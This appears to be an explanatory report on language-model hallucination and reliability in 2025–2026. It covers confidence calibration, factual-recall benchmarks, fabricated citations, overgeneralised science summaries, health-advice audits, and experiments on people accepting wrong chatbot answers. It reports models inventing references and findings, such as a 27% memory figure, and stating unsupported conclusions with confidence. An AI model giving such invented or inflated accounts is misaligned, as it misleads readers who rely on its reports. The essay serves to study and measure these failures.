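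On ordinary trivia, newer models usually state higher confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to state a confidence with each answer. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one from the same model, the right one had the higher confidence about 94% of the time for Sonnet and 96% for DeepSeek. These figures are rough because the test had 99 questions and each model got only eight or nine wrong.

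Asking the same question three more times was a weaker guide, at 79% for Sonnet and 77% for DeepSeek. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight recurred in all three repeats. Rewording the request for a confidence estimate also moved 4–9% of the answers across an 80% cut-off, even though the answers had not changed. If a product warned readers about every answer below 80% confidence, some of its warnings would therefore depend on how a hidden prompt was worded.

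### Scores on factual recall

Tests of factual recall usually forbid search, so that they measure what a model can recall from training. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on it, ahead of the newer GPT-5. When Kalai and colleagues ran the full SimpleQA in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly and about 28% incorrectly, and declined almost none.

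In November 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It deducts one point for each wrong answer, as in the proposed rule at t = 0.5, so the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and those three scored barely above zero.

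Scores have risen quickly since then, as later results from Artificial Analysis show:

| | Best net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Slightly above 0 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | Grok 4 ranked first |
| Earlier in 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| Later in 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Version 1.1, from October 2026 | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

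Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the last step probably understates the improvement.

With 79% right and a net score of 67, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. For every 100 questions, then, about 12 of its 91 full answers are false. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 this is 12/21, or about 57%, which is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are false.

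Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. They give wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share or less. They must also get no more than about 65% right, since higher accuracy would have put them among the top three net scores. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43, and a Gemini 4 version that got half the questions right would overtake it. Which model is better for a reader therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

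### Did scaling make models more truthful?

In 2023, Marcus claimed that scaling (training larger models on more data) had made model output sound more authoritative but not more truthful. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues in 2024, gave this some support. The study compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Early models often avoided a question, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

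That finding is now out of date. A model that stops declining to answer will usually give more right answers and more wrong ones, as GPT-5-mini did when told to guess, but its net score on AA-Omniscience rises only if the right answers increase faster. Net scores on the original questions rose from about zero to 44 within a year, so by this measure the newest models are clearly more truthful than their predecessors.

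Developers changed much more than size in that time, so the trend alone can't show what scaling contributed. Comparisons between models of known size are more useful. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that larger models tended to answer more questions correctly but were not always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the new version of the test. In the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the larger chat model in each of the three families was both more accurate and better calibrated than the smaller one.

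Marcus was therefore wrong that scaling doesn't make models more truthful, at least if truthfulness means getting more facts right. His point about their authoritative tone was stronger. Axios reported in May 2026 that hallucinations seemed to be declining, but that the remaining errors were still written in polished, very confident language. Scaling also doesn't reliably make models abstain, so a larger model can get more facts right than a smaller one and still give more false answers.

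## Answers to science and health questions, 2025–2026

In tests of factual recall, the answer is usually a name, a date or a number. An answer about science can be wrong about more things, including the claim itself, the study behind it, how widely the study's result applies, and how far researchers agree. Audits and experiments published in 2025 and 2026 found errors of all these kinds, mostly in models that developers have since replaced. By late 2026 the best model could solve research-level physics calculations almost without error, but that skill is weak evidence that a model reports other people's research correctly.

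### Four ways to mislead

In 2024 researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put fake studies of it online. The papers blamed it on too much screen time, named a university that does not exist, and included the line "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks chatbots were suggesting bixonimania to users who described their symptoms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* The chatbots' error was a false fact, the simplest of the four faults, and anyone who read one of the papers could have caught it.

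A reference can mislead because the paper does not exist or does not contain the claim. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study he had co-written in 2018. Claude wrote that the study proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. He and his colleague had run poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed what the participants wrote about environmental change. They did not look at memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper.

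Illingworth noticed the error only because the paper was his. The summary read like an abstract, and a precise figure such as 27% makes a claim look checked. Other readers could have found the mistake by checking the paper, but people often ask for a summary because they don't plan to read it.

A model's summary can also state a broader conclusion than the study supports. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it added safety, which the trial's stated conclusion did not mention. A reader would have to compare the two texts closely to notice.

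Presenting an open question as settled is the hardest fault to catch. In a study published in JAMA Network Open, researchers gave 21 models 29 medical cases, beginning with sparse details such as a 30-year-old woman's abdominal pain. Doctors keep several diagnoses in mind at that stage, but the models tended to settle on one too soon. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they were wrong 80% of the time, though they did well once they had fuller information. If the diagnosis a model gives is a real possibility, looking it up won't reveal the problem, because the patient would have to know which other possibilities the answer left out.

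### Invented references after Galactica

Galactica's invented references embarrassed Meta in 2022, and later models also invented references. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of the references it supplied for short literature reviews, compared with 18% for GPT-4. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon (2025) found a rate similar to GPT-4's in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

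Linardon's team asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for reviews of three mental disorders, each with at least 20 references. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered treatment through apps and websites. The researchers then searched for every reference in several databases and, where necessary, in the journal issue itself. The table shows how many they could not trace to any real publication:

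| | General overview | Digital treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 |

Of the 176 references, 35 were invented, 64 pointed to real papers but got some detail wrong, and 77 (44%) were entirely correct. GPT-4o invented references much less often for depression than for the two less-studied disorders, as the theory of rare facts would predict. But the team generated only one review for each prompt, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

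The request for 20 references may have made fabrication worse, because only about a dozen trials had tested digital treatments for binge eating disorder. GPT-4o's answer could have included other relevant work or a note that there was little research, but it listed 24 references, nearly half of which did not exist.

GPT-4o gave 33 of the fabricated references a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, and 21 of those DOIs led to a real paper on an unrelated subject. Someone who checked only that the link worked would not have noticed that those 21 references were fabricated.

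The article's discussion section also mistakenly gives 77 as the number of real references with errors, when 77 is the number without any. The abstract's statement that "nearly two-thirds" of the references were fabricated or inaccurate seems to come from the same mistake. The correct share is 99 out of 176, or 56%. Readers can also go wrong by trusting a peer-reviewed abstract, though the data in this paper are enough to correct the error.

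Evidence on whether newer models still invent references is mixed. Illingworth writes that invented references have "pretty much stopped" in his own use. But in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a test on a common skin condition, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less helpful but also less misleading. The rate of fabrication probably depends largely on whether a model searches before it answers, because copying a reference from a web page is easier than reconstructing one from memory.

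However, search does not guarantee a complete list. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a test in which three models had to find the articles on a given topic, and each missed more than 60% of the relevant ones. A reader who opened every link could find that each paper was real and correctly described and still get a false picture of the field.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

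LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide comes from the largest study of this fault, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A model overgeneralised when its summary had a broad conclusion and the original did not.

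On 100 medical abstracts, the newer models in the study, which the researchers tested in March 2025, produced these shares of broad conclusions:

| | Plain request for a summary | Request that stressed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
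| *Original abstracts* | *20%* | |

Telling the model not to introduce any inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common in every newer model tested with that request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nobody knows why. A user who adds such an instruction may well trust the summary more when there is less reason to. Setting the randomness to zero made such conclusions less common in the older models that allowed it, but most people use chatbots through a website that has no such setting.

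Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, while the models' were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. That figure is an odds ratio, which can make a difference in percentages sound larger than it is. For example, the study reports that the odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high in LLaMA 3.3's summaries as in the original abstracts, but in the study's table the share of broad conclusions rises from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times. The gap between models and experts is still large, but smaller than most readers would take "five times" to mean.

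The definition of a broad conclusion also covers some harmless changes. One trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which counted as a broad conclusion because it used the present tense. That change would mislead few readers, and many would have drawn the same inference themselves. Leaving out that a trial lasted 26 weeks is more serious, because a doctor might need to know it.

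The researchers recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share of broad conclusions was twice that of the abstracts. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. All ten models are now old, and the results can't show how often current ones overgeneralise. Illingworth still finds that overclaiming, such as reporting a correlation as a cause, is the most common fault in the summaries he reads. He cites a 2026 study of six models in which extra instructions in the prompt reduced such errors.

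### The health audit

More than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to OpenAI figures cited in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). In the most widely reported test of such advice, published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and his colleagues judged half of the chatbots' answers problematic.

The researchers collected the answers in February 2025 from the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek publicly available at the time, so the results were more than a year old when published. Each chatbot received ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for a total of 250 answers.

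Tiller's team picked subjects where misinformation is common. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they also wrote the prompts to "strain" the models towards bad advice. One question was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes there are some. People do ask questions like that, and a good answer would challenge the assumption. But the researchers acknowledge that their approach may overstate how often ordinary questions get bad answers.

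Two experts in each subject graded the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They counted an answer as problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The grades therefore reflect likely consequences as well as accuracy, and an answer could fail by omitting something important. The experts rated 126 answers acceptable, 75 somewhat problematic and 49 highly problematic.

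The chatbots gave nine highly problematic responses to closed questions, which often had one correct answer, and 40 to open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list. They did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. This is probably because health agencies publish a great deal of consistent advice about vaccines, whereas much of the writing about diet and training is folklore or marketing.

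Some answers made a settled question look open, the opposite of the fault in the JAMA study. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Grok's answer on COVID-19 vaccines had "elements of false balance", as if scientists were still debating whether the vaccines protect against severe illness. More hedging would not fix an answer like this, because it already expresses too much doubt.

BMJ Group describes the answers as confident, with few caveats. Yet *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026) reports from the audit that 179 of the 250 responses recommended seeing a health professional. Gemini did so most often (44 of 50) and ChatGPT least often (28 of 50). The two descriptions are compatible, because advice to see a doctor does not tell readers which claims are doubtful. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, and Tiller considered both reasonable.

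Journalists and press officers made mistakes when they summarised the audit. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, but the audit found that one in five of all answers was highly problematic, which is two in five of the problematic ones. BMJ Group's press release says 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the five did not differ significantly in quality. Grok's total of problematic answers, including the milder ones, was probably 29.

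Less adversarial tests have produced better results. When Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots the kinds of questions patients ask when seeking advice, 22% of Claude's answers and 43% of Llama's were problematic. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13% across the four chatbots. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a newer test covering a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers. Four of those answers came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. No answer was potentially harmful.

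These tests differ in subject, grading and the age of the models, so they don't measure progress directly. The wrist study is also small, with 11 answers from each chatbot. A chatbot that got nearly a quarter of such answers wrong would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of giving 11 good ones in a row.

### Fifty physics problems

Agents, which are models with tools such as web search and the ability to run programs, do far better on well-defined research problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. Most require adapting a known method to a new case, and the answer is a number or set of numbers that nobody could guess.

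| Problems solved, out of 50 | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems, at an average cost of about $2.30. It failed only one, which required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved that problem either. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents can now match world experts at calculations of this kind, across more fields than any one physicist knows.

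Search made little difference overall, and because each agent was run only once, most of the gaps between the two columns could be due to chance. Many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature, so the models must have memorised large parts of it. Search also introduced some errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used its starting data instead of the data in the question, a mistake it did not make without the web. Gemini and GLM applied five-dimensional formulas from another paper to a four-dimensional problem.

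These scores do not establish how reliably a model reports research, partly because an agent can test a calculation as it goes, by running a program or trying a special case. It can't derive what Illingworth found in his workshops, so it has to read his paper to know. A model's memory is least reliable for small studies like this one, which few other texts mention.

The grading also covered only the final number. *PHYRD* (2026), a separate collection of physics problems, is based on the premise that a matching number does not establish that the argument behind it is valid. In medicine, a right answer can come with bad evidence. For *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models whether one thing causes another and which papers support the answer. Most of the models recognised every true hypothesis, but GPT-4o recognised only 54%. All of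 them struggled to support their claims with verifiable evidence, though GPT-4o did this better than the others. A model could also recognise every true hypothesis simply by calling every hypothesis true.

Chandra and colleagues add that a precise calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a worthwhile question and made it calculable. Many health questions never become calculable. For example, deciding whether a supplement is worth taking requires weighing studies that disagree, and there is no correct number to check the answer against.

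### When the expert is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked them and consulted the physicists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. A physicist who assumed that any disagreement was a hallucination would have rejected these correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports similar problems in other tests. Experts who regraded leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations, and found that models scored close to the maximum.

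How much a disagreement should count against a model depends on the task. Suppose that a physicist gets 90% of a set of calculations right, a model gets 98% right, and their mistakes are unrelated:

only the physicist is wrong: 0.10 × 0.98 = 9.8%

only the model is wrong: 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%

When only one of the two is wrong, it is the physicist rather than the model about 84% of the time. The result is different if both are recalling the findings of obscure papers, and the physicist is still right 90% of the time but the model only 60%. The physicist alone is then wrong in 6% of cases and the model alone in 36%, so when only one is wrong, it is the model about 86% of the time. The same person can therefore reasonably defer to a model on some questions and overrule it on others.

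Distrust can also be a mistake when a model is reporting research, if the task is narrow enough. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered set questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, did not invent or distort anything in 75 answers, while smaller models from the same companies made a few such errors. In 62 of its answers, GPT-5 added information that the human experts had not given, so an expert who treated every unfamiliar detail as an invention would have been wrong each time. In 67 of the 75 answers, GPT-5 also left out something the experts had included, so they had good reason to keep reading the papers.

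### A disclaimer and a scientist

Two preregistered experiments in Germany tested whether a disclaimer or the apparent speaker affects how much people trust an answer about science. Both used a made-up chatbot called ChatAI. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a conversation that correctly explained how such sunscreens work and whether they are risky.

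In the first experiment, in October 2023, half of the 508 participants also saw a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be poor. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Participants who saw it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

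Inattention does not seem to explain the result, which did not change substantially when the analysis left out the 55% of participants who failed a check on whether they remembered what they had been told about the data sources. The disclaimer may have been too general, like the advice to see a doctor in the health audit. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were much more strongly connected with their ratings.

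The second experiment, in February 2024, gave 1,059 new participants the same information, attributed either to ChatAI or to a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 out of 7 against 5.11) and found the information more credible when it was attributed to the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had expected people to trust the chatbot more, reasoning that machines seem free of personal bias. However, participants saw the scientist as more objective, which accounted for most of the difference in trust.

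Both sources scored well above the midpoint of the scale, so the chatbot's disadvantage was modest. People rated both sources higher when the conversation appeared gradually, with typing indicators, than when all the text appeared at once. Commercial chatbots also display their answers gradually, which may earn them some trust unrelated to accuracy.

The experiments can't show whether people over-trust wrong answers, because all the answers were correct. Had the disclaimer worked, it would have made correct information less credible. The preference for the scientist has a similar drawback, since participants rated the chatbot lower for an equally accurate text. They also read a prepared conversation about a subject that mattered little to them, and most were undecided or negative about chatbots at the time.

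## What people do with wrong answers: experiments of 2026

Three studies published in 2026 deliberately gave participants wrong answers, unlike the German experiments on sunscreen advice. In one, participants adopted about three-quarters of the wrong answers from a chatbot. In another, access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses. The third let people check facts, and most did, but those who visited more web pages were no more accurate. Financial incentives combined with immediate feedback reduced over-reliance without making people less likely to accept correct answers, but participants given both still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

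### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

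Most participants had a ChatGPT window beside each question, which they could use or ignore. It ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with hidden instructions. For each question, the chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

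| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5% |

A chatbot that answered correctly therefore raised participants' accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and one that answered incorrectly lowered it by about 14 (15 in the abstract). These figures include questions on which participants never opened the chat, so the effect must have been larger when they did.

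The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting wrong answer the chatbot gave, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm because it leaves those people out.

Access to the chatbot slightly improved overall accuracy, to about 51%, because the gains were larger than the losses. But average confidence rose about twice as much, from 65% to 77%, and did not fall significantly among participants who happened to get more wrong answers.

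Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator. They measured both using the questions on which participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. Across all three experiments, participants adopted the wrong answer 73% of the time, which counted as surrender. They rejected it and answered correctly 20% of the time, which counted as offloading, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7% of the time. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw put the share of wrong answers adopted at "over 80%", slightly above even the first experiment's figure.

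This measure records people's answers but not how much they thought about them. Someone who worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake would still count as having surrendered. The term "surrender" therefore implies more than the data can establish, although the rise in confidence suggests that many people did not examine the answers closely.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The researchers had expected this to increase reliance on the chatbot, but these participants consulted it about as often as those without a limit (50% of questions against 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). The limit mainly made people worse at the puzzles. Without AI, accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% right when it was right, compared with the 47% that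 people managed alone without a limit, but only 12% right when it was wrong.

### Six questions about films

Shaw and Nave's puzzles ask for a number, and their analysis did not treat "I don't know" as a separate outcome. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made abstention their main measure in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants could leave an answer blank or say they didn't know. The five experiments had 3,132 participants and used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always answered the questions incorrectly.

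In Study 1a, participants could put each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. To remove this problem, the researchers saved three of its answers to each question and used them in all the later studies, showing one at random. In Studies 1a to 3 participants had to ask for the advice, while in Study 4 it appeared beside every question automatically. The table covers the groups who had no money at stake:

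| | Abstained, without AI | Abstained, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence after each answer, averaging 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Being asked for a rating may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why so few abstained in that study even without AI.

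The few correct answers from people with AI may have come mostly from the AI's saved suggestions rather than from their own knowledge. At least one of those suggestions was correct by the researchers' answer key. It said the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, which the key accepts. Another gave the *Beckham* team white shirts with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how the coders treated the shirts. The groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

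Unrequested advice had about the same effect on abstention as advice that people had to ask for. A much larger effect was unlikely, because participants in Studies 2 and 3 were already asking for advice on more than five of the six questions. Still, Study 4 shows that the effect doesn't depend on someone deciding to consult an AI, which matters for search engines that show a generated answer to everyone.

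Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less certainty before answering when an AI offers them fluent advice. People may instead need as much certainty as before but have become more confident because they believed the advice. This explanation is simpler and fits equally well, since someone who is 76% sure of an answer has no particular reason to withhold it. The fall in abstention would then be a result of over-trust, not a separate effect of AI on judgement. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet tell these mechanisms apart.

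Press coverage made results from several studies look like one comparison. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, abstention fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The abstention figures come from Study 1b, the accuracy figures are averages over Studies 2 to 4, and the confidence figures come from Study 2, where abstention fell from 17% to 1%. The article also says payment raised abstention from 3% to 8%, but this compares unpaid people in Study 1b with paid people in Study 3. The article reports the direction of each change correctly, but no single group of participants showed all of them.

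### Who checks, and with what

Neither of these teams recorded whether participants looked anything up elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question, write to the chatbot, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is more reliable than asking people afterwards whether they had checked.

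Most participants checked either nearly every answer or none. Eighty-two visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. On any given question, 36–38% of participants opened neither an ordinary page nor an AI tool. The chatbot's answers contained working links, but hardly anyone followed them, and the linked pages made up only 1% of the ordinary pages visited.

Whether participants checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They turned to ordinary web pages more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but they were poor at judging which questions were too hard. Suspicion led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

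Answers were more accurate among people who visited more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine, but not among those who visited more ordinary web pages. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a second AI tool can combine several sources, while someone reading web pages tends to stop at the first page that agrees with the chatbot.

The choice of questions also made ordinary search less useful. For each question, the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which non-primates were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and many pages wrongly call it the first. Someone who looked up the chatbot's wrong answer, "Asian elephants", could easily find a page that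 confirmed it. Another question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers accepted 2009, for France, but concede that 2000, for Estonia, is right on a slightly different reading of the question.

There is also reason to doubt that the second AI source caused the improvement. Participants did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but they may differ in other ways, such as patience or skill at searching. Their advantage was clear when the original chatbot was right but not significant when it was wrong, so the evidence that a second AI protects against a wrong answer is weak.

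The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants saw neutral answers, and the other half saw the same content with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm version did not significantly change how often people checked or how accurate they were. But when the chatbot was wrong, the warm version about doubled the odds that a participant agreed with it. Yazan and colleagues call this an indirect effect, because warmth seemed to influence which source people sided with, not whether they looked for one. They describe the effect as specific to wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong.

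These participants probably checked more than people do in everyday life. Every page had a search button, and their pay included a small reward for accuracy. They had also all agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, a requirement that led many others to abandon the survey.

### When deferring is reasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but nobody told the participants how reliable the model was or which answers were wrong. They had to go by their experience of other chatbots. The researchers put the same six questions to three leading chatbots in July 2026 and published the replies. By the study's answer key, ChatGPT and Gemini each got five right, so a confidence of 76 out of 100 was about right for someone used to either.

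Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be the best policy. Their own data show how good the system has to be. If a chatbot is right a share q of the time, and people use it as they did in the first experiment, then:

change in accuracy = q × 25.2 − (1 − q) × 14.3 percentage points

Accuracy rises whenever q is above about 36%. The threshold is low because people did badly on these puzzles on their own, so they had little accuracy to lose. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the same uncritical behaviour would raise accuracy by about 21 points.

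However, a good average result doesn't make it reasonable to defer every time. Someone who accepts that the ball costs 10 cents has skipped a check that takes seconds: the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20 instead of the $1.10 given in the puzzle. But someone who hasn't seen the film can't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle, so the alternatives to accepting the model's answer are to search or say "I don't know".

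People also sometimes defer too little. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers of varying skill and confidence. Their performance improved, but by less than it could have, partly because they gave too much weight to their own judgement. This fits older research, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. This may be because people hold on to opinions they already have but readily adopt someone else's when they have none, as most people would have none about a minor film character's hairstyle.

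Planting errors helps researchers isolate deference, because random assignment keeps the wrong answers from falling mainly on the hardest questions. But the researchers also chose the error rates, which affect how many false answers people accept. If people follow 80% of wrong answers, they accept 40 false answers per 100 questions from a chatbot that is wrong half the time, and eight from one that is wrong 10% of the time. The second figure is a guess, because people might follow nearly all the errors of a more reliable chatbot. None of the three studies varied the chatbot's overall reliability, so they can't show whether people do this.

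The tasks also differ from science questions. The puzzles contain all the information needed to solve them, and the film questions concern details few people care about. Yazan and colleagues' questions on animal behaviour and plant diversity come closest, but each has one short answer. A summary that exaggerates the results of a drug trial gives readers no wrong option to reject, and they may not notice that there is anything to check. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often people accept such errors.

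### What reduced over-reliance, and by how much

The largest reduction came from Shaw and Nave's third experiment. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
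| Wrong answers followed, when consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Right answers followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants became more selective as well as more sceptical. The gap between how often they followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones grew from about 8 points to about 35.

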